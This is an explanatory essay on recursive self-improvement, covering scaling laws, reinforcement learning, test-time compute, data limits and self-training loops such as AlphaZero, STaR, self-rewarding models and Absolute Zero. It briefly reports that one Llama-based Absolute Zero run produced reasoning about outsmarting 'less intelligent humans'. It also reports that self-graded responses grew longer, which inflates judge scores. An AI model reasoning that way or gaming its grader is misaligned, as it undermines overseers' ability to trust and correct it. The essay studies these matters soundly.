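# Recursive self-improvement and the ways AI systems improve: data, compute, automated search and learned learning

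## What can change when an AI system improves

Recursive self-improvement is the idea that an AI system could design a better AI system, which would design a better one, and so on. Conitzer (2026) defines it in roughly these terms in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*. The idea seemed futuristic for decades, and Conitzer thinks it became plausible only recently, as AI systems became capable at programming, mathematics and research.

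AI systems also improve without recursive self-improvement. Engineers can use the same method to train a better model by collecting more text or buying more processors. In other cases, a researcher or, increasingly, a program finds a better method. Arguments about self-improving AI often treat these cases as the same. Distinguishing them requires knowing roughly what a training run consists of and which parts of it a person or a program could change.

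### Training one model

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The numbers inside the function are its parameters. Small models have millions and the largest have more than a trillion. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are no better than random guesses.

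Training needs a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are, called the loss. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If that probability was one half, the loss is 1 bit. If it was one quarter, the loss is 2 bits, and if it was close to one, the loss is close to zero. The loss for a whole text is the average over its tokens.

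Calculus then supplies, for each parameter, the slope of the loss: how fast the loss would rise or fall if that parameter went up slightly. The full list of slopes is the gradient. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

In this rule, θ is the parameters, L is the loss, ∇L(θ) is the gradient, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If a parameter is 0.50, its gradient is 3 and the learning rate is 0.01, its new value is 0.50 − 0.01 × 3 = 0.47. The computer repeats this many thousands of times, each time on another batch of text. Most real training runs use more elaborate versions of the rule. The popular Adam optimiser, for example, keeps running averages of past gradients. People wrote these versions too, and the rules don't change during a run.

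Each training step requires arithmetic operations, and their total number is called the compute. It grows with both the size of the model and the amount of text. The architecture and hyperparameters must be chosen before training starts. The architecture is the set of operations the model applies and how they are connected. Hyperparameters are settings that training does not learn, such as the learning rate or the number of layers. Because a model can lower its loss on its training text partly by memorising it, researchers test it on text they held back from training.

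In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) start from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's 1997 definition of machine learning, which says that a program learns if its performance at some class of tasks, by some measure, improves with experience. They call the preferences that steer this learning "inductive bias", which can be built into the choice of data, the loss, the architecture or the optimiser. In conventional machine learning, people specify all of this in advance and don't change it during training.

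That gives two loops. The inner loop trains one model under one set of choices. The outer loop changes the choices, runs the inner loop again and compares the results. Mathematicians call this arrangement bilevel optimisation, and Qu and Lu (2026), in *Bilevel Autoresearch*, give its standard form:

minimise F(φ, θ\*(φ)) over φ, where θ\*(φ) minimises f(θ, φ) over θ

In the simplest case, φ is the learning rate, f is the loss on the training text, θ\*(φ) is the set of parameters that training reaches with that learning rate, and F is the loss on held-out text. (Actual runs stop well short of either minimum.) A person can run the outer loop by hand, or a program can run it. Someone must give the program a search space, which is the set of candidates it can try, and an evaluator, which is the test or score used to decide which candidate is better.

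### Six ways to improve the same model

In 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released a benchmark that trains a small language model for five minutes on a single graphics processor. It then measures the model's loss, in bits per byte, on text held back from training. The table lists six ways to lower that loss if the time limit and anything else about the set-up can be changed.

| Way to improve the model | What changes | What stays fixed |
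|---|---|---|
| Train on more text | The data | Update rule, architecture, hyperparameters |
| Train for longer | The number of update steps | Update rule, architecture, the collection of text |
| Try 100 learning rates and keep the best | One hyperparameter | Update rule, architecture, the list of 100 candidates, the evaluator |
| Search over layouts | The architecture | The search space, the search procedure, the evaluator |
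| Learn the update rule | The formula that turns gradients into parameter changes | The procedure that trains the new formula, the evaluator |
| Let an AI system edit the search program | The code that proposes and selects candidates | The procedure for making the edits, the evaluator |

Training changes the parameters in every row, but the rows differ in how much of the surrounding system changes too. In the fifth row, a trained model called a learned optimiser replaces the hand-written rule above. In the sixth, the outer loop itself becomes something to improve.

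Qu and Lu tried the sixth on Karpathy's benchmark. In their plain version, a chat model from the Chinese company DeepSeek proposed a change to the settings, a program trained the small model for 300 seconds, and the change stayed if the loss fell. Each run consisted of thirty trials and lowered the loss by an average of 0.009 bits per byte, from a starting point of about 1.1. In the full version, the DeepSeek model also had two sessions per run in which it read the search's source code and the log of past trials, identified a weakness, and wrote new Python code to fix it. One addition used an idea from tabu search, a technique that bars a search from repeating its recent moves. The average reduction in loss rose to 0.045 bits per byte. In a third version, these sessions could only freeze or release settings and pass on written hints, and the average reduction was 0.006, no better than the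 plain search.

The fivefold difference rests on only three runs per version. The full version's runs gained 0.065, 0.011 and 0.058, so one of the three barely beat the plain search. Qu and Lu gave each version the same number of trials, but the code-writing sessions took extra model calls and time. A plain search given the same total calls and time might have closed some of the gap. Qu and Lu interpret the logs as showing that the DeepSeek model kept proposing the same kinds of change on its own, and that the new code forced it to try others. If they are right, extra trials alone would not have helped the plain search much, but nobody ran that comparison.

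### Resources or method

A resource-driven improvement is a gain from running the same procedure with more data, compute or search trials. Training on more text or for longer is a clear example. A method change is a gain that requires altering the procedure, its search space or its evaluator. Rewriting the search program seems to be an equally clear example of this.

The rows between them can be labelled only after specifying which loop is supposed to stay fixed. In the search over layouts, every new architecture is a new method for the inner loop, and the winning model may do its arithmetic in a way that no earlier model did. The outer loop keeps repeating the same procedure. It draws a candidate from the same search space, trains it, scores it and moves on, and it would do the same with ten times the compute. An architecture search therefore changes the method of the training run, but the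 search itself improves its results only by using more compute. Similarly, Pu and colleagues point out that training a learned optimiser changes how the model learns but not the procedure that trains the optimiser.

Whether a gain is resource-driven depends on which loop is being considered, and there is always a larger one that could be chosen instead. Even Qu and Lu's rewritten search program came out of a fixed routine of four calls to the DeepSeek model, in an order they had set. Once the procedure is named, the question can be tested by doubling its budget and changing nothing else. If the results get better, the gain is resource-driven with respect to that procedure. If they have stopped getting better, further progress requires changing something. A search over learning rates reaches that point quickly. The best of 100 sensibly spaced values is usually so close to the best possible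 one that trying 1,000 gains almost nothing, and trying more learning rates can't produce a better architecture.

Model size is hard to classify in this scheme because adding layers changes a hyperparameter and, strictly, the layout too. Researchers still tend to treat a larger version of the same design as an increase in scale rather than a change in method, because a rule chosen in advance can set the size from the available compute. That seems reasonable as long as the design still works at the larger size. If engineers have to rework the design to keep a large training run stable, part of the gain comes from the change in method.

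### What counts as recursive self-improvement

Unlike any of the six changes, recursive self-improvement requires the improved model to help produce its successor, though authors disagree about how much the model has to do.

Good, a British statistician, made the argument before the phrase "recursive self-improvement" was in use. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. That much is nearly true by definition. Good then concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, but this doesn't follow from the definition alone, because each better machine may face a harder design problem than the last, or may have to wait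 for experiments and chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also argues that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some necessary input runs short.

Cunningham and colleagues suspect that the phrase "recursive self-improvement" began with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who made it popular. He called such a system a "seed AI", which a passage reproduced in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham 2026) describes as an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Unlike Good's machine, which already outdoes every human when the process starts, a seed AI can start out weak and work on small parts of itself, although Yudkowsky expected truly recursive effects only after it had reached general intelligence.

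*When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote for Anthropic's research institute in June 2026, reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that can design and develop its own successor without human help. It states that no such system existed at the time. Clark has also described a "prosaic" version, in which AI gives the laboratories a compounding boost in productivity while people continue to work there. Cunningham includes this version in the same collection.

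The broadest definition of recursive self-improvement covers any influence of a model's capabilities on later improvements. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists Karpathy and Elon Musk among those who use the term this way. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, consider it plausible that a modest form is already under way, with AI models producing better training data for the next generation. Cunningham and colleagues object that almost every technology in human history would qualify if contributing to its own improvement were enough. The objection is fair, since engineers have long used computers to design computers, for example.

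A narrower technical usage concerns the mechanism of improvement, regardless of autonomy or speed. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), the criterion is whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *What Improves, Who Drives It* that a system can keep producing better agents with an update strategy that never changes, so better agents do not establish that the system has become better at improving. Pu and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. The agent can add an instruction to its own prompt to run the tests first, or revise the rule that selects examples for its next round of training, but they count neither change as recursive. For them, the process becomes recursive when the agent revises the procedure it uses to change such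 rules and then applies the new procedure in later rounds. For instance, it might replace a simple adjustment based on failure counts with a search over several candidate rules. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, require only that the system take part in modifying itself, keep the modification, and use the revised version for later tasks and improvements.

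How one classifies Qu and Lu's experiment depends heavily on where one draws the boundary of "the system". The small model improved but did not help write the search code, which came from a DeepSeek model that did not improve. Only the search program both changed and helped to find later gains. Qu and Lu leave improving the routine that rewrites this program in the same way to future work. The whole assembly could meet Zhou and colleagues' definition, but it falls far short of Anthropic's.

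Here, recursive self-improvement has the broad sense of improvement in which a system's gains help produce its next gains. People may still be part of the process, and progress need not be speeding up. For example, an AI model that writes useful code for the team training its successor qualifies, even if the team chooses every goal and the pace of progress stays the same. Training a model on twice as much text is not enough by itself. Cunningham and colleagues use a separate term, self-sustaining acceleration, for the stronger possibility that progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute.

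## More data and compute with an unchanged method

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the compute used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Developers kept increasing it partly because they could predict the effect. A laboratory can train a series of small models, fit a curve to their losses, and forecast the loss of a much larger model before training it. Researchers call these curves scaling laws.

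### The loss formula

The best-known scaling law comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted their final losses to this formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training text. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having too small a model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on too little text. A and B set the size of these terms, while the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Both terms are power laws, so multiplying N by ten divides A/N^α by the same number whatever N was.

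Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6ND operations. For each token, running the model takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and computing the gradient takes about four more.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The table applies these constants to two models. The first has 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the same as Chinchilla, a model the team later trained. The second has ten times as many of each.

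| | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (operations) | 5.9 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²⁵ |
| E | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| A/N^α | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| B/D^β | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.81 |

As compute rises 100-fold, the loss falls by about 0.12. These losses use natural logarithms, so the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token rises only from about 14% to about 16%, but the gap between the loss and its floor E halves, from 0.25 to 0.12.

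### Dividing a budget between size and text

A fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that size and text should grow equally, by a little over three times each for the same increase. They attributed part of the disagreement to the earlier study's use of one learning-rate schedule for runs of every length, which made training on less text look less effective than it was.

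DeepMind tested its rule for dividing compute between parameters and training text by comparing Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used about the same compute, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text, and did better on a wide range of tests. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. Since the compute was about the same, this gain came from a change in method, the better rule for dividing it.

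These constants are now mainly of historical interest. Scaling laws are tricky to fit, a problem to which Weng (2026) devotes a section of *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, and Hoffmann and colleagues got one of their fits wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from a graph in the original paper and refitted the formula. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and the published exponents were rounded too coarsely. The published constants imply that about 70 tokens per parameter is best, which contradicts the 20 used for Chinchilla itself. The corrected constants (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478, β = 0.3658) imply about 20. With them, the 100-fold increase in compute in the worked example lowers the loss from 1.97 to 1.89, an even smaller drop than with the published constants.

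The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter has held up better than the constants. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the published parameter counts for all 50 models listed disagreed with a standard formula, by as much as 15.2%. They repeated the analysis with three versions of the counts and got a ratio of about 20 each time.

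That ratio minimises loss for a given training budget but doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so developers who expect many users often train one on far more text than the ratio suggests. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, call this overtraining and estimate that Meta overtrained Llama 3 70B by a factor of ten.

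Loss was still falling in 2026. In November OpenAI published the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out text from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Raschka (2026) takes the data as evidence in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, has not reached a plateau. That seems right, at least for code. But the curve can't show how much of the fall came from extra data and compute, because OpenAI may have changed its methods between models. A model trained on a larger share of code would also score better on this test without extra compute.

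### Why a small fall in loss can matter

The formula gives diminishing returns in loss. In the worked example, halving the gap to the floor takes 100 times the compute, and halving it again would take about 100 times more again. Whether this makes scaling a poor investment depends on how loss relates to what people want models to do.

Many useful tasks consist of a long series of steps, and one mistake can ruin the result. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, work out what this implies in a simple case. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake. It then completes t steps with probability p^t. The longest task it can complete with probability s is

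H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With s set to one half, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time can complete a task of about 69 steps. At 99.5% it can complete about 138 steps, and at 99.9% about 693. Going from 99% to 99.5% would raise the score on a test of single steps by only half a percentage point, but it doubles the length of task the model can complete.

This is a good reply to anyone who infers from flattening scores on short tests that models have stopped becoming more useful. It doesn't by itself show that the returns to compute are large. As a rough illustration, suppose that errors per step fell in proportion to the gap between the loss and its floor. A 100-fold increase in compute would then halve the errors and double the length of task a model could complete. If compute grew fivefold a year, that would take almost three years. Yet in METR's measurements on software tasks, which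 Sinha and colleagues cite, task length doubled about every seven months. Either errors fall much faster than loss does, or much of the gain came from something other than scaling up pretraining.

Sinha and colleagues also ran experiments in which the model needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave it a list of common words, each paired with a number. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and Google's Gemma 3 models, with 4 to 27 billion. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. The larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns, and the benefit of size did not seem to shrink as models grew, though the experiments covered at most four sizes per family.

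Even so, the accuracy of the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. The simple formula would predict a much longer run from near-perfect first steps. It assumes constant accuracy, but models make more mistakes when their context contains their own earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues confirmed this by planting errors in the record of previous turns. Larger models had the same problem, but letting the model reason before answering fixed it.

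### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers usually train a model by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Pretraining loss does not depend on this stage, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

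The returns follow a different curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time measuring them, mostly on maths problems. With the model and the training problems fixed, they found that the share of held-out problems solved, R, depends on the compute C roughly like this:

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^k)

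R₀ is the share of problems solved at the start, and R_max is the ceiling on that share. C_mid is the compute needed to achieve half of the possible gain, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. For the paper's own recipe, k was about 2, which means that three times C_mid gives 90% of the possible gain and ten times C_mid gives 99%. Pretraining loss also has a limit but approaches it far more slowly.

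The curve is useful for forecasting. In the longest run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters, a fit to the first half closely predicted the second half. The ceiling, however, depended on the recipe, and more compute alone could not raise it. Doing the arithmetic in the model's final layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison, well beyond the variation of about 0.02 between repeated runs. Starting from a larger model also helped, and it passed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

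Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes returns that look more open-ended. The model's success rate on the training problems rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, and its accuracy on tasks it had not trained on also rose smoothly. This result doesn't rule out a ceiling, because the middle of an S-shaped curve also looks nearly straight when plotted this way. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives both the S-curve and the straight line as approximations to one underlying process, and reports that fitted curves predicted later training well in some domains and badly in others.

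Cheng and colleagues also asked whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it more consistent at things it could already do. They compared the share of problems that a model solved in one attempt with the share that it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. Training usually raised the one-attempt share and lowered the 1,024-attempt share, as one would expect if it mainly made the model repeat its most successful approaches. But on a planning task called BoxNet, where the original Qwen3 model rarely succeeded, training on maths raised the one-attempt share from 3.8% to 9.9% and the 1,024-attempt share from 34.0% to 51.0%. In a separate comparison, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach that did not appear in any of the original model's 16 answers to the same question, though 16 answers are too few to show that the original model could never have used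 it.

### Longer reasoning at the time of use

More compute can also improve answers after training. The model can write out a longer chain of reasoning, make many attempts, or work as several copies in parallel. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* calls this test-time scaling and notes that it typically leaves no lasting change in the model. The gain is therefore resource-driven, and each new question requires the extra compute again.

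Thinking for longer before answering can have a large effect. Sinha and colleagues tested how many steps of a running-total task models could carry out in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, answering without written reasoning, could not complete four steps. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built from it, completed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. These models also differ in their training, so the figures do not isolate the effect of thinking for longer.

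Repeated attempts help less evenly, improving results on some problems much more than on others. The original Qwen3 model solved only 34% of BoxNet problems with 1,024 attempts at each, because it had almost no chance on most of them and a fair chance on the rest. If it had had a 3.8% chance on every problem, about 120 attempts would have solved 99% of them. Someone must also be able to tell which attempt is correct. That is easy for a program with a good set of tests, and much harder for an essay or a business plan.

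Combining parallel attempts doesn't always help. Sinha and colleagues found that pooling several outputs from a small model did not reproduce the benefit of a larger one. But Meta found that several agents collaborating on a problem outperformed a single agent given extra time to think, and took about as long to answer.

### Where scaling runs out

Text is the hardest training input to increase by spending more money. Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public text written by people was about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected language models to be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. With compute-optimal training, that stock would be enough for a run of about 5 × 10²⁸ operations. Epoch AI estimated that the largest run of known size, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶. If the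 compute used in the largest runs grew fivefold a year, it would increase by the remaining factor of 100 in less than three years. Overtraining would use up the text sooner.

The dates are uncertain. An earlier paper by the same group projected that high-quality text would run out by 2024. The group revised its estimate after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages could outperform curated collections, and that models could be trained on the same text several times without much harm. Progress would not stop when the text ran out, because developers could keep enlarging the model, which shrinks A/N^α while leaving B/D^β unchanged. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could be equivalent to up to another 100-fold increase in compute before the gains levelled off. Model-generated text might also add to the supply.

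Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) measured the limits of rereading by training hundreds of small models for *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*. They count repeated text as if it were new in the formula above, then add a penalty for memorising it. In the simplest version, the penalty is P × R × N/U, where U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of extra passes through them, and P is a fitted constant. The penalty is therefore greatest when a large model has little text. With 500 million tokens and a fixed amount of compute, the best model according to the Chinchilla formula has 700 million parameters and reads the text ten times. According to their fullest version, it has 2.2 billion parameters and reads the text three times. When they trained both, the larger model's loss was about 0.14 lower. They also found that a much stronger setting of weight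 decay, a hyperparameter that keeps parameters small, cut the penalty by about 70%. A change of method can thus lower the loss a model reaches on the same text, though these experiments don't show whether the figures hold for models a thousand times larger.

Chips and electricity also limit how fast training compute can grow. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training compute can grow faster than this for a while if leading companies take a larger share of the chips or run them for longer. Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs supplied about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, but that runs would reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027.

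Building more capacity is slow. Epoch AI estimates that very large data centres, which can need more than a gigawatt of power, typically take one to three years to build. Meta's Hyperion site may take four or five. Companies are still planning for rapid growth. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's internal forecast is for its capacity to grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to more than ten in 2027. Cunningham and colleagues add that capital, and eventually the growth of the whole economy, could limit compute.

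The method may also stop working before data and compute run out. Hoffmann and colleagues found that their data curved slightly where a power law would give a straight line, so their smallest and largest models gave different projections. In reinforcement learning, Khatri and colleagues found that some design choices made training unstable after about 4,000 hours. Small batches of problems looked better early on, but large batches performed better as compute grew.

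Some methods instead help little in small models and a lot in large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, an architecture that uses only part of the model for each token. In this example, the architecture saves a tenth of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ operations and three quarters in a run of 10²⁵. A laboratory that tested it only in small runs could easily discard it.

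## Systems that produce their own training data

Language models have learned mostly from text that people wrote, and that supply may run short. A developer with spare compute can also have a model generate its own training examples. The model attempts a task many times, and an evaluator scores the attempts. A program then trains the model on the good ones, and the improved model makes the next batch.

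The loop depends on the scoring. Let p_θ(y) be the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to an output y. Training on y moves the parameters in the direction ∇ log p_θ(y), which makes y more likely. If the model draws y from its own distribution and nobody discards anything, these moves cancel out on average:

average of ∇ log p_θ(y) = 0

For example, if a model answers "yes" to a question 70% of the time, about 70% of its samples will be "yes", which is what it already predicts. Training on those samples changes the model only by chance. Now suppose an evaluator gives each output a score of 1 (keep) or 0 (discard). The average move becomes:

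average of score(y) × ∇ log p_θ(y)

A model usually gets some of its attempts right. If 20% of them are correct and the evaluator keeps only those, training on them makes correct answers more likely. The model produces the attempts, but the information about which ones are correct comes from the evaluator.

### Self-play

A program can use the rules of a board game to score its own play. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone.

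AlphaZero's neural network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of the final result, v, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. Before each move, the program runs a tree search. It simulates many continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, or that it has rarely tried. The share of simulations given to each move forms a second set of probabilities, π. These are usually better than p, because the search has looked ahead. AlphaZero plays both sides, and at the end of the game the rules determine the result, z. Training then lowers this loss:

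(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the estimate v towards the actual result, and the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search. The third, weighted by a constant c, keeps the parameters small. The network learns to produce in one step moves that used to require a search, so the next search starts from better guesses.

DeepMind used 5,000 processors to generate games and 64 newer ones to train AlphaZero on those games. After four hours of training, AlphaZero had overtaken Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. Fully trained after 700,000 steps, it won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

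Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, independently developed much the same method, called expert iteration, for the board game Hex. Their experiments suggest that the gain comes from using the network to guide the search. They first trained a network to imitate a plain search, and it played about as well as the search, winning 87 of 162 games. When they used the network to guide the search, the guided search won 97% of its games against the plain one. Using the network made the search about half as fast, but doubling the number of simulations in the plain search gave a win rate of only 56%.

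After further rounds, the program won 75.3% of games against MoHex 1.0, a version of the reigning champion program, when both ran 10,000 simulations per move. Its training curve had not flattened. Anthony and colleagues explain that in each round, the network can't become stronger than the search it imitates, so it would eventually stop improving once looking ahead no longer found better moves than the network chose on its own.

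### Keeping the reasoning that reaches the right answer

Unlike games, most questions have no rules that a program can follow to check an answer. In *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used an answer key instead. They gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, ten worked examples and then thousands of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. GPT-J wrote out its reasoning and an answer to each question. A program kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, and the team trained the original GPT-J on it. The resulting model then tried all the questions again.

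In this loop, the model learns nothing from questions it gets wrong, so it stops improving once it solves no new ones. To get past this limit, Zelikman and colleagues added the correct answer to the prompt as a hint whenever the model failed. The model then wrote reasoning that led to that answer, and they removed the hint before training the model on the reasoning.

| Version of GPT-J | Accuracy on everyday-knowledge questions |
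|---|---|
| Ten worked examples, no training | 36.6% |
| Trained on the answers alone | 60.0% |
| Trained on its own filtered reasoning | 68.8% |
| The same, with hints for failed questions | 72.5% |

GPT-3, about 30 times larger and trained on the answers alone, scored 73.0%. On school maths problems, accuracy rose from 3.1% to 10.7%, a much smaller absolute gain, and the hints hardly helped.

The starting model has to get some answers right for the loop to begin. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not start it even on addition. Checking answers against a key also accepts bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. With five options, a random guess is right a fifth of the time. When the team made the model's sampling more random to get more usable examples, more wrong reasoning reached correct answers and the trained models got worse. In mathematics, a proof checker avoids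 this problem because it verifies every step.

Later work has found side effects of this loop, which is closely related to the reinforcement learning that now follows pretraining. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that STaR's gains in accuracy often worsen calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes models whose scores on a fixed set of coding tasks rose and then collapsed as training continued, so the loop can become unstable even with a reliable pass-or-fail check supplying the reward. It also cites earlier evidence that repeated rounds raise success on the first attempt while making answers less varied, similar to what Cheng and colleagues found.

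### Models that grade their own answers

Grading responses against an answer key requires someone to write the key, and many requests, such as those for advice or an essay, have no single correct answer. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the model grade its own responses. They first trained Meta's Llama 2 70B on 3,200 examples of good responses written by people and 1,630 examples of how to grade a response. In each round, the model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored each out of five, averaged over three gradings. A program paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest, and training made the model more likely to produce the higher-scoring one.

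Before any self-rewarding, the model won 9.94% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4. This rose to 15.38% after one round and 20.44% after two. The model also became better at grading. Its rankings of response pairs matched people's 65.1% of the time before it was trained on the 1,630 grading examples, which the team had checked against human rankings, and 78.7% afterwards. The two rounds of self-rewarding raised this to 81.7%. That last gain is small but interesting, because a better grader could supply better training data for the next round.

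The win rates probably overstate the improvement. The average response more than doubled in length over the two rounds, and judges tend to rate longer responses more highly. People also preferred the later versions in a blind comparison, but it covered only 50 prompts and the judges were the researchers themselves. Maths and logical reasoning improved little, so Yuan and colleagues infer that the method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows. This is unsurprising, since the model also produces the scores. The researchers expect the gains to level off in practice, but did not run enough rounds to find out where. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to extend the approach to maths by having the model judge individual steps of a solution.

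### Models that set their own tasks

In the loops above, apart from self-play, people still supply most of the questions or the examples a model uses to write new ones. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own tasks. Each task has a program, an input and an output. The model writes the program and input, and Python runs the program to find the true output. The model then has to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or reconstruct the program from examples. A filter throws out programs that crash, use unsafe packages or give different outputs on two runs.

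A correct solution earns a reward of 1. The reward for setting a task depends on s, the share of several attempts that solve it:

reward = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

Tasks that the model always solves or never solves therefore earn nothing, and the hardest solvable ones earn the most.

The loop started from a single program that returned its input unchanged. It raised the average score of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Coder on standard code and maths tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The maths score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although every training task was about code. Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. On tasks like those used in training, the smallest model levelled off, while the other two were still improving after 200 steps.

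The name "Absolute Zero" describes only this stage of training, since Qwen had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code. Zhao and colleagues report that their best 7-billion-parameter model beat earlier ones trained on human-written problems by 1.8 points, but it started from a different version of Qwen than the strongest rival. When both started from the plain Qwen2.5-7B, the rival, trained on 57,000 curated problems, scored 48.6 and Absolute Zero scored 46.8. Learning to set better tasks contributed little, as the score without it was 45.4. A version built on Meta's Llama 3.1 produced some worrying reasoning about outsmarting "less intelligent humans", and Zhao and colleagues conclude that such systems still need oversight.

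In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested which part of the Python check keeps this kind of loop stable. Their model wrote programs and predicted what each would print. The researchers switched the task filter on or off, and rewarded answers either for matching the true output or for agreeing with the model's other answers to the same task. They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language in which every program has exactly one output.

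| Filter on tasks | Answers earn reward for | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Matching the true output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreeing with each other | 0.67 | 0.60–0.63 |
| Off | Matching the true output | 0.002–0.006 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Off | Agreeing with each other | 0.002–0.007 | 0.18–0.38 |

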